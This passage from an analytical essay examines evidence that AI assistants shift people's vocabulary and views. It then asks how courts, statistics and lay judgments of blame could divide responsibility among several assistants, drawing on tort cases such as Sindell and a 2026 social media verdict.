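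Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted words in more than 15 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. They adapted a method epidemiologists use to estimate excess deaths in a pandemic. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and subtracted this expected frequency from the actual one. Their preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), gives the details. The share of 2024 abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that LLMs had processed at least 4.5 per cent of them. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected.

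Combining many such words raises the lower bound to 13.5 per cent of all 2024 abstracts in the published version, and to as much as 40 per cent in some groups of papers. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied a similar method to civil engineering and estimated 15.3 per cent for the same year.

New research topics are unlikely to explain why some words were used more than expected in 2024, since nearly all of those words were stylistic. During the Covid-19 pandemic, nearly all the words with excess use described content, such as "respiratory".

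*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) argues that the change is small because it affected slightly over a thousand words out of tens of millions. That comparison probably understates the change, since most of those millions are very rare, while some of the affected words, such as "potential" and "crucial", are common.

These figures estimate how many abstracts an LLM processed, not how much authors' own vocabulary changed. An author who accepts "delves" from ChatGPT might never choose the word unaided.

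### Unscripted speech

People speaking without a script can't paste in a chatbot's words, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted conversation from 824,634 podcast episodes. To identify words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, they had GPT models edit human texts and recorded which words became more common.

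As a baseline for each word that ChatGPT favours, Yakura and colleagues used a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release and that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent above this baseline (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 63). It was about 30 per cent above in education and business podcasts, 9 per cent above in a general sample and slightly below in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common. When they repeated the analysis with 28 earlier, false release dates, they found no such rise.

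*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found more AI-associated words in unscripted podcasts about science and technology. According to the paper, some other kinds of speech, such as rural sermons, would probably show no change.

The rise in "delve" didn't last. By April 2026, when the data end, the word was 15 per cent below its baseline in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below in the general sample, though "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained above theirs. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word because it marked them as AI users, and that OpenAI changed its models. If the first explanation is right, ChatGPT first increased the word's use and then indirectly reduced it. A study that compared only 2022 with 2026 would record a decline and miss the earlier rise.

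### From words to preferences

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. When asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's word 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Only 15 participants had noticed the pattern.

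That last result does measure a preference, but only between two names for a cup, minutes after the game. Vocabulary is good evidence that people have absorbed some of an assistant's output without noticing, but poor evidence of whether they would now rather rent or buy a home.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave a random 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Among those who used it extensively, nearly 70 per cent more essays took no side. However, participants chose how much to use the model, and 28 of the 55 let it write little or nothing. People without a firm view may have relied on it more, and randomly assigning access doesn't correct for that.

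The second study by Abdulhai and colleagues has a better baseline, which is how people revised their own essays in 2021. That year, 86 students drafted essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions, while the models' edits were larger and all moved the essays in the same direction. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

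Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. An earlier analysis had classified 21 per cent of the reviews as written or heavily edited by LLMs. Those reviews gave scores a point higher on average, and put less weight on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility and scalability. The qualities that a field's reviewers reward are fairly close to a collective preference. But reviewers who delegate their reviews to an LLM may already have been more lenient, and they may not share the criteria in the LLM's text.

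There is strong evidence that assistants have changed the words people use, reasonable evidence that they change the positions expressed in people's writing, and thin evidence that they have changed what populations want.

### How similar the models are

The three developers' models moved the student essays in the same direction, which makes it harder to divide such a change among them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour on a larger scale in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and converted every response into a list of numbers representing its meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

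Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these figures exaggerate the convergence. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues had compared such answers only with answers to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold for convergence. Pairs from the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so part of the effect remained. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be.

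*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty labs for one-word answers to 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches rather than scoring meaning. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the tree answers. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80 per cent of responses. Among American undergraduates surveyed around 2004, 31 per cent named oak first, and the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 shared categories. The comparison is imperfect because the students were listing as many examples as they could.

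Much of this similarity may predate the training that turns a model into an assistant. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, started with a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. They trained it to answer requests with a small set of examples, including metaphors about unrelated topics. The model still favoured one comparison for each of four of the five topics they tested. Adding a single example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model kept comparing time to a river. The researchers had to repeat an implausible comparison five to seven times before the model adopted it. They conclude that this stage of training mostly reveals and amplifies tendencies that models learned earlier. Overlapping training data could therefore explain a shared slant.

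Models that agree about trees and metaphors may still disagree about housing or abortion. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) study something closer to preferences, which is the solutions that models mention for climate change. They report that specialised models can preserve a broader range of solutions, so some assistants may differ more than general-purpose ones do.

### Why similar systems hide the split

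Suppose researchers have data on 100 regions. For each region r, they know how much people use assistant A, how much they use assistant B, and the percentage y_r who prefer renting. They fit the equation

y_r = α + β_A · a_r + β_B · b_r + e_r

Here a_r and b_r measure the region's use of A and B, in standard deviations from the average region. β_A and β_B are the effects of a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of A and B, α is the average percentage, and e_r covers all other influences, assumed to be unrelated to use. Suppose the true effects are 3 points for A and 1 for B.

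If the regions that use A most also use B most, in exact proportion, then a_r = b_r everywhere and the equation becomes

y_r = α + (β_A + β_B) · a_r + e_r

The data can now determine only the sum of the effects, 4 points. Effects of 3 and 1 fit exactly as well as 2 and 2, or −10 and 14. Adding more regions or years won't help if use of the two assistants always moves together.

In practice, use of A and B would match closely but not perfectly. If the correlation between them is ρ, there are n regions, and other influences have a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors of the estimates are

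SE(β_A + β_B) = σ · √( 2 / (n(1 + ρ)) )

SE(β_A) = σ · √( 1 / (n(1 − ρ²)) )

As ρ approaches 1, the standard error of the joint effect stays small, while that of A's own effect grows without limit. With 100 regions and σ = 5 points, the 95 per cent margins of error are:

| Correlation between use of A and use of B | Joint effect | A's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.4 | ±1.0 |
| 0.9 | ±1.0 | ±2.2 |
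| 0.99 | ±1.0 | ±6.9 |

In the last row, researchers who estimated the effects correctly would report a range of 3 to 5 points for the joint effect and about −4 to 10 points for A's effect. They would need about 4,800 regions to reduce A's margin of error to 1 point.

Small errors in the usage data can also shift credit from one assistant to the other. Suppose the correlation between use of A and use of B is 0.99, and the figures for B are exact, but those for A contain random errors whose variance is a tenth that of A's real use. Even with unlimited regions, the regression would attribute about 0.5 points to A and 3.5 to B, when the true effects are 3 and 1, though the total would be nearly right. A developer could therefore reduce its apparent share by publishing less accurate usage data.

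The regression also assumes that the two effects add together. The data cover only regions with neither assistant and regions with both, so without that assumption they provide the top and bottom rows of the v(S) table but not v({A}) or v({B}). If each of those could be anything from 0 to 4 points, A's Shapley value could also be anything from 0 to 4.

### What could separate them

One possible way to apportion a change in language among models is to track words that they add at different rates. Suppose model A's edits add "delve" to 10 per cent of texts and "showcase" to 4 per cent, while model B's add them to 4 and 10 per cent. If "delve" rises by 2.4 percentage points across all texts and "showcase" by 1.8, solving two simultaneous equations shows that A edited 20 per cent of texts and B edited 10 per cent.

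The calculation becomes sensitive to small errors when models favour the same words. If A's rates were 10 and 9 per cent and B's were 9 and 10, the same amounts of editing would raise the two words by 2.9 and 2.8 points. Misreading the second figure as 2.9 would change the estimates from 20 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B to about 15 per cent each. The regression had the same problem, but there the models' regions overlapped rather than their vocabularies.

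Real models seem closer to the fragile case. Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models and found none that shared rare answers more often than their general habits would predict, although the test had little statistical power because it used only 96 questions. When Parikh pooled the pairs, models from the same family did share rare answers. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) found that current classifiers struggle to tell which model wrote a text. They also tried a linear method that allows for differences between models and prompts, and concluded that researchers' use of LLMs is varied and keeps changing.

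Marker words are also unstable. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes earlier work by Geng and Trotta in which some of ChatGPT's marker words declined while others kept rising, as people edited the output and adapted to it. Even a perfect marker would show only which model had edited a text, not which model had changed the writer's mind.

Staggered release dates have worked better for attribution in at least one case. GPT-3.5 dominated the market for about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, so Yakura and colleagues had little need to separate its effect from those of rivals. They measured something close to an add-first effect on speech in that period. They acknowledge that attribution has become harder now that people use models from many providers.

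A later assistant is harder to study this way because it reaches people whom earlier ones have already influenced, which is also a problem in a trial of one assistant. Effects also take time to appear. "Delve" peaked about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, so assistants released a few months apart would produce overlapping rises. The word's decline is also hard to attribute to one cause, because it began around the time OpenAI made GPT-4o free and the public learned to associate "delve" with AI.

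Regional differences in availability could help separate two assistants' effects on preferences if some regions had B but not A and were otherwise similar to regions with both. No study found so far has used such a difference, and existing comparisons between countries are not a substitute. In the preprint by Kobak and colleagues, the lower bound on LLM use was at most 4 per cent for the UK and Australia but above 15 per cent for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Authors in the latter three may use LLMs more, or native English speakers may be better at removing the telltale words. Neither explanation depends on which assistants were available. Even a real gap in availability would not rule out substitution or interference.

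### Dividing by usage share

If the data show only the joint effect, an analyst can fall back on dividing it in proportion to usage. Suppose systems A, B and C account for 60, 30 and 10 per cent of all use, and together they shifted preferences by 10 points. Their shares are 6, 3 and 1 points. Courts have occasionally divided damages by market share on similar reasoning, which a later section covers.

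If effects add up, assistant j's correct proportion of the shift is

β_j · u_j / Σ_k β_k · u_k

where u_j is how much people use it and β_j is its effect per use. This equals its usage share only if every assistant has the same effect per use. If C's answers were three times as influential as the others', the correct division would be 5, 2.5 and 2.5.

The evidence of similarity gives this assumption some support. If assistants push people in nearly the same direction with nearly the same words, we have less reason to expect their effects per use to differ greatly. Dividing responsibility by usage is therefore most defensible when assistants are similar, which is also when regression is least able to separate their effects.

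Although models give similar answers, some follow the rest more closely than others. Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were given the other models' answers, on a scale where one extra bit means they were half as likely on average. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.00 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, although the same company makes both. GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier GPT models. A company's usage share over several years therefore combines models that may have had quite different effects. Two assistants that give the same answer may also differ in how convincingly they argue for it.

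The analyst also has to define a "use". Counting messages gives a corrected comma the same weight as a complete essay. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, the essays of extensive users differed from those of light users. Counting minutes or accepted words would give different shares. Usage data are another obstacle. Parikh's census, for example, weights every model equally, however many people use it.

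Dividing responsibility by usage also ignores whether the assistants duplicate or depend on each other. In version 2 of the running example, where any one assistant is enough and their Shapley values are equal, the same usage figures would still give a division of 6, 3 and 1. In version 3, where A and B are both required, C would be assigned 1 point for an option it never mentions.

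## How people judge responsibility when several causes are enough

Usage shares, Shapley values and degrees of responsibility can divide responsibility for the same shift in preferences in three ways, and a court or regulator would have to persuade people to accept one of them. Psychologists have studied how people judge responsibility when there are several causes, mostly with team games in which everyone can see what each player did. No experiment found so far covers several AI assistants that shifted a population's preferences, so the results below come from experiments about counting triangles, building ships and hacking bank accounts.

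### Counting triangles in a team

In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had 69 people each play ten rounds of a game in a team with three computer players. Participants had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complex diagram. They then saw everyone's errors and rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

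Three groups played under different rules. In one, the team won if its players' errors added up to six or less, much as contributions add up in version 1. In another, the team won only if nobody was off by more than two, so it needed every player, just as version 3 needs both A and B. In the last, one exactly right answer was enough, just as one assistant is enough in version 2.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared the ratings with three predictions. Suppose a team loses if any player is off by more than 2, and one player is off by 4 and another by 3. The team would still have lost if only one of them had done better, so the but-for test gives both players 0. Matching responsibility to the size of the error gives them 4 and 3. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, scaled to 10, gives them 5 each.

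The degree of responsibility did best, with a median correlation of 0.61 with each person's ratings, against 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching. It was the best fit for 52 participants, and matching was best for the other 17. The but-for test wasn't the best fit for anyone, which suggests that few people would accept its result for version 2, that no assistant is responsible.

Still, a correlation of 0.61 leaves a lot unexplained. Participants also blamed players more for larger errors, even when the size didn't affect the result. In version 1, all three assistants have the same degree of responsibility for the full 10-point shift, but people would probably hold A, which contributed 5 points, more responsible than C, which contributed 2.

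The blame people assign to a team member can depend on which teammates failed, even when the number of failures is the same. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) tested this in three experiments with teams whose members had unequal roles. Suppose a team wins only if Cara, Dan and at least one of Ann and Ben succeed, and only one of the four does. Participants blamed Ann more if the successful player was Cara than if it was Ben. Three players failed in both cases, so splitting a fixed amount of blame equally among them would give Ann a third each time. Her degree of responsibility, however, is 1/2 if Cara succeeded and 1/4 if Ben did, because Ben's success made hers unnecessary.

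### How critical a player seemed beforehand

One of Zultan and colleagues' results did not fit the players' degrees of responsibility. When all four players failed, participants blamed Cara and Dan more than Ann and Ben, although that degree is 1/3 for each of them.

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) suggested that people combine criticality, which is how important a player seems before anyone acts, with pivotality, which is how close the outcome came to depending on that player. The degree of responsibility measures pivotality. The paper's rule for criticality gives 1 to a player the team cannot do without, and splits 1 equally among players who can replace one another. Cara and Dan therefore get 1 each, and Ann and Ben get 1/2 each.

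Forty people rated how critical one player was in various teams, then how responsible that player was for various results. The rule predicted the criticality ratings very well (a correlation of 0.97). The responsibility ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with criticality alone, 0.77 with the degree of responsibility alone, and 0.90 with a weighted combination of the two.

Combining criticality with the simple but-for test did almost as well, at 0.89, so the overall fit barely distinguishes the two measures of pivotality, but ratings in specific situations do. The table shows ratings of one player in four situations with the same team rules, and therefore the same criticality for that player.

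| Other changes needed before the result depends on the player | But-for test | Degree of responsibility, out of 100 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 33 | 48 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 58 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The ratings rise in the order that the degree of responsibility predicts, but less steeply. Criticality could matter just as much. In two situations where the degree of responsibility was 1/2, the average rating was 25 for a less critical player and 66 for a more critical one.

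Criticality could even reverse the order given by the degree of responsibility. When all four players failed, participants held a player more responsible if the team had needed everyone to succeed than if one success would have been enough. The degree of responsibility is 1/4 in the first situation and 1 in the second, where any player could have saved the team. Similarly, when several bystanders watch an attack, each feels less responsible than a lone witness would, even though any of them could have helped.

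This suggests that people's judgments of version 2 could depend on its description. If the outcome is described as the three assistants jointly succeeding in shifting preferences, any one was enough, so each has a criticality of 1/3. If it is described as their jointly failing to leave preferences alone, all three had to stay neutral to succeed, so each has a criticality of 1. The degree of responsibility is 1/3 under both descriptions. If people reason as they did in the games, they would blame each developer more under the second description, so a claimant's lawyer would presumably choose it. Nobody seems to have tested this with assistants.

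### "Another assistant would have done the same"

A contributor can be necessary but easy to replace. In the heist film *Ocean's 8*, the gang needs both a pickpocket and a hacker, but pickpockets are easier to find. In *If not me, then who*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) tested whether people hold a contributor more responsible when that contributor is harder to replace.

Participants read about a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. They saw who had helped and who else could have, then rated each helper's responsibility from 0 to 100. The ship always got built, and the instructions stressed that all three helpers had played an equal part. Half the participants judged gears in a machine instead of craftspeople.

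Wu and Gerstenberg's model calculates the chance that someone would have filled the gap:

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

where p_i is the probability that replacement i would have been available. The higher this chance, the less responsibility the model predicts. Each of the three experiments had 100 participants.

| What varied | Model's correlation with average ratings (craftspeople, gears) | Participants judging craftspeople whom equal ratings fitted best |
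|---|---|---|
| Number of replacements | 0.99, 0.96 | 18 of 50 |
| Number and availability of replacements | 0.91, 0.92 | 17 of 50 |
| The same, plus the helper's own availability | 0.92, 0.98 | 10 of 50 |

The correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than such a high number would usually be, because the first experiment had only four levels, from no replacements to three, and Wu and Gerstenberg chose the value of p that fitted best. The degree of responsibility would have predicted a similar pattern. The second experiment is a better test because it varied how busy the replacements were. A craftsperson with four busy replacements scored about 70, and one with four free replacements scored 63. The difference is small, but the number of replacements cannot explain it.

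A developer could use the same reasoning in its defence, arguing that if A had not influenced people, B or C would have. This fits the story behind version 2 in which everyone asked A first. The fitted model gives a craftsperson about 88 with no possible replacement and 60 with a certain one in the first experiment, and 77 and 64 in the second. If these figures carried over, the defence would reduce A's responsibility by between a sixth and a third, whereas the but-for test would reduce it to 0.

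Each extra rival would also lower A's score by less than the one before. If each rival had an even chance of taking over, the figures from the first experiment imply that one rival would lower A's score by 14 points and a second by 7 more, but even a hundred rivals would leave it at about 60. Under formal scores that divide responsibility equally among equivalent assistants, A's share would keep shrinking towards 0. A sizeable minority of participants would apparently not lower A's score at all, since they rated craftspeople only by what they had done.

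The experiments covered only good outcomes. Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for harm, and cite an experiment by Falk and Szech in which people were more willing to have a mouse killed for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Traders could tell themselves that somebody else would do it. That shows how people excuse their own actions, but a jury might judge them differently. People may also treat AI differently when things go wrong. In an experiment on AI warning systems in cars, summarised in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame*, people gave active assistants more credit than blame.

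The defence is also weaker if B and C actually pushed people the same way in the same week. They would then be contributors rather than replacements, and the team games would be a closer comparison.

### Dividing blame between people and AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and US about an AI that hacks bank accounts. In some versions the user ordered the hacking, and in others the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method. One experiment presented the AI as a single system, while another split it into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

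| Scenario | User | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders hacking, one AI | 87 | 47 | 134 |
| User orders hacking, AI in two parts | 93 | 48 and 50 | 191 |
| AI chooses hacking, one AI | 50 | 74 | 123 |
| AI chooses hacking, AI in two parts | 28 | 70 and 79 | 177 |

(The third total differs by 1 because of rounding.)

Total blame exceeds 100 in every row, so participants were not dividing a fixed amount, but their ratings of one party still depended on the others. When the AI chose to hack, splitting it in two reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had acted the same way. Adding a negligent developer also reduced the user's ratings but had little effect on the AI's. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame*, likewise found that blaming one agent more was associated with blaming the other less, whether the agents were humans or machines.

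Splitting the AI also roughly doubled its combined blame, from 74 to 149, much as splitting A into a model and a guideline raised its total Shapley value. These figures are only roughly comparable, because blame ratings are not percentages of the total blame and Carro and Lagnado collected them from different groups in separate experiments.

Other researchers kept the total responsibility from exceeding 100. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people about a bank team that made a mistake with loans. Participants moved a slider between the two team members, so giving one more responsibility gave the other less. They assigned a human 7 to 13 more points when the other team member was an AI than when it was a human, apparently because they thought the AI had less freedom to act. They did this even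 when they imagined that they were the human.

In Carro and Lagnado's study, by contrast, people blamed the AI more than the user when the AI chose to hack. The results may differ because Carro and Lagnado described exactly what each party had done, while the bank's investigators could not say which team member had made the mistake. A jury that can't tell what an assistant contributed may therefore be more willing to blame the person who used it.

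Jurors may also have to leave some contributors out. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 mock jurors in the US to divide 100 per cent of the fault for AI-related accidents among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the total again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where the AI had received one, depending on the method of counting.

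Similarly, if C's developer were missing from a trial about all three assistants, its share of the responsibility might go to the people who used the assistants instead of to A and B.

### Where the formal scores fit

The degree of responsibility predicts fairly well how people rank contributors to a team's result, provided the contributors were about equally critical. It predicts poorly how much more responsibility people assign to one contributor than to another.

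People assign equal shares when their answers must add up to 100 and nothing distinguishes the parties. When Nyilasy and colleagues' participants judged two human colleagues, they gave the first employee between 51 and 55 points. The participants who rated all three craftspeople equally could give each of them a high score, so they were treating the contributors as equals without dividing responsibility among them.

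Some judgments follow neither pattern, partly because people care about more than causal structure. In *The dice are cast* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Kareev, 2010), players chose between dice with different prices and odds, and their team won if the total was high enough. More participants judged players by the die they chose than by the number they rolled. In Carro and Lagnado's study, people also blamed a human more than an AI for the same act. The agent who chose to hack the banks scored 94 if human and 74 if an AI. None of the formal causal scores depends on what kind of agent acted.

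### What these judgments can support

Findings like these can help predict how juries will respond. For example, Nguyen and colleagues showed participants how their percentages would change what the victim received. Participants rarely moved a party across a threshold that would change who had to pay, which suggests that jurors' percentages mostly reflect whom they blame. But the participants judged short written scenarios, while real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. Jurors who divide fault between platforms, as in the Los Angeles case covered in the next section, also have to work out the causal structure, which researchers explained to participants in the team games.

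The findings can also help a regulator anticipate which rules the public would accept. Most people would probably find it absurd to clear all three developers in version 2 because no single one was necessary, but many would probably think it fair to modestly reduce a developer's responsibility for being replaceable.

Experiments on people's judgments cannot show that a division of responsibility is correct. Chockler and Halpern built their score partly to match intuitions about close and lopsided votes, so its success in experiments is evidence about those intuitions. People also make mistakes about the facts their judgments depend on. If three replacements each have a 75 per cent chance of being available, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one is. If each has a 25 per cent chance, the combined chance is 58 per cent. Wu and Gerstenberg note that people tend to think these two combined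 chances are much closer than they are. A jury that made this mistake about B and C could give A too large a discount, even if every juror agreed on the percentage.

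## How courts and regulators divide responsibility among platforms

Courts often have to divide responsibility without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, has several rules for cases with more than one wrongdoer, and each handles this uncertainty differently. American courts developed the main rules in cases about fires, gunshots and drugs. In 2026 lawyers used some of them against social media platforms. Those cases concern addiction and mental health, and no ruling found so far divides responsibility for a change in preferences.

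### The substantial-factor test

In a California negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant's carelessness was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The state's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Judges usually add the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. They leave this test out when each of several independent causes was enough to produce the harm. The classic example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed.

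In version 2 of the running example, where any one assistant is enough, A, B and C could therefore all be substantial factors if everyone heard the same slant from all three. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, dropped the phrase "substantial factor" in 2010 because it caused confusion. It recommends the but-for test plus a separate rule that counts each of several sufficient causes. This approach gives much the same result as the NESS test.

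The test works less well when each contribution is tiny. In the earlier market with 1,000 feeds, each developer could argue that its part of the 20-point rise was trivial. California courts have partly dealt with this problem in asbestos cases. A claimant with cancer has to show that exposure to a defendant's product was a substantial factor in the risk, but not whose fibres started the cancer. A very small exposure may still not count.

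In negligence cases, courts compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care, not if it had never existed. For A in version 1, this is the earlier comparison with a more careful model, which gave an effect of 4.5 points.

### Paying together or separately

When several defendants are liable, the liability rule determines how much the claimant can collect from each. Suppose the shift costs an industry £30 million, a jury assigns 50 per cent of the responsibility to defendant A, 30 per cent to B and 20 per cent to C, and B is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the industry can collect the whole £30 million from A, which can then try to recover C's share. Under several liability, A owes £15 million and C owes £6 million, and the industry loses B's £9 million share.

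Joint and several liability treats the harm as indivisible and lets the claimant be paid before anyone works out shares, which postpones the problem of the missing baseline. Several liability requires the percentages from the start but provides no formula for them. California uses both. Under Proposition 51, which voters approved in 1986, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own percentage of non-economic losses such as pain.

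Pierre Dehez and Samuel Ferey proposed a formula in *How to Share Joint Liability* (2013). They consider wrongdoers who act one after another, where the later harm would not have happened without the earlier acts. Suppose a careless driver injures a cyclist and causes £60,000 of harm. A careless ambulance crew then adds £30,000, and a hospital's mistake adds another £30,000. If d_j is the harm that party j adds, the Shapley value makes party i pay

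Σ_{j ≥ i} d_j / j

The driver alone pays the first £60,000. The driver and the crew split the next £30,000, and all three parties split the last £30,000. The driver therefore pays £85,000, the crew £25,000 and the hospital £10,000, a total of £120,000. Their but-for effects are £120,000, £60,000 and £30,000, a total of £210,000. Dehez and Ferey also consider weighted versions of the Shapley value, which would let a court charge a party more for worse conduct.

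The formula assumes that none of the later harm would have occurred without the earlier party. That would suit assistants if B's slant worked only on people whom A had already made receptive. It doesn't suit version 2, where B and C could have produced the shift without A. If everyone asked A first, the formula would attribute all 10 points to A, which seems right, but it would do so by assuming that B and C needed A to produce the shift.

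### When nobody can tell who did it

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and one of them hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun the shot had come from, so the injured man couldn't prove that either hunter was the but-for cause of his injury. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't fired the shot, and held both liable because neither could. This rule is called alternative liability.

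The court assumed that there was a definite answer about what would have happened if either man had not fired, and that only the evidence was missing. Everyone who could have fired the shot was also before the court. The rule would fit a case in which exactly one of three assistants had persuaded a person and the usage logs had been lost. The rule fits version 2 poorly, because complete logs could show that all three assistants persuaded everyone in the same week.

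*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved many more possible culprits. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed a tumour years later. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't identify the one whose pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would owe a part of the damages equal to its market share unless it could show that it hadn't made the pills her mother took. The court later added that liability was several, so a claimant who sued companies with 80 per cent of the market could recover only 80 per cent of her loss.

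Market-share liability makes sense over many claims. If a company sold 30 per cent of the DES and 1,000 women were harmed, it probably caused about 300 of the injuries. Paying 30 per cent of all 1,000 claims costs it about the same as paying those 300 in full. This reasoning holds only if every company's product was equally dangerous, and it doesn't account for substitution. If that company had never sold DES, many of the mothers would have taken another company's version, and their daughters would have been harmed anyway. The court's rule therefore divides the harm by whose pills probably caused it, even though each company's but-for effect could have been small.

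New York went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), where a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy was liable even if it proved that a particular mother had not taken its pills. Its liability depended on the risk it had created for the public at large, which is closer to the question of who is responsible for changing the preferences of a whole population.

People who use AI assistants usually know which ones they used, but not how much each one changed their preferences. Dividing responsibility by market share, like the earlier division by usage share, is accurate only if every assistant has the same effect per use. Courts have often refused to apply market-share liability to products that differ in how dangerous they are, such as asbestos products.

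### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harm to Kaley, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She blamed her use of the two platforms for depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube, so Meta owes $2.1 million of each sum and YouTube $900,000.

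Jurors reached that division in two stages. In the first, they used Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta to decide whether the company had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. They then answered similar questions about its failure to warn users of the danger. The court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube began with the same questions. In the second stage, jurors used a third *Verdict Form* to set the damages and give each company a percentage of responsibility for her harm.

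The jurors' baseline was therefore a carefully designed Instagram with adequate warnings, not a childhood without Instagram. Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, narrowed that baseline further. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) describes a ruling on expert witnesses in which Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that a company could not be negligent for allowing certain content to appear. It could be liable for a feature of its own platform if the feature's negligent design was a substantial factor in the injury. Jurors had to imagine the same posts and videos without features such as infinite scroll, separately for each platform.

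Judge Kuhl allowed experts to testify if they focused on the platforms' design. The companies had objected that the experts extrapolated too far from their data and ignored other explanations. No ruling found so far deals with an expert who estimated how much of one person's harm came from each platform. In a later order, Los Angeles County Superior Court (2025) let Meta argue that content had caused K.G.M.'s injuries, but found enough evidence about Instagram's features to send the case to a jury. The order's remark that courts have rejected a "but-for" test concerns immunity under Section 230, not how to prove causation in negligence.

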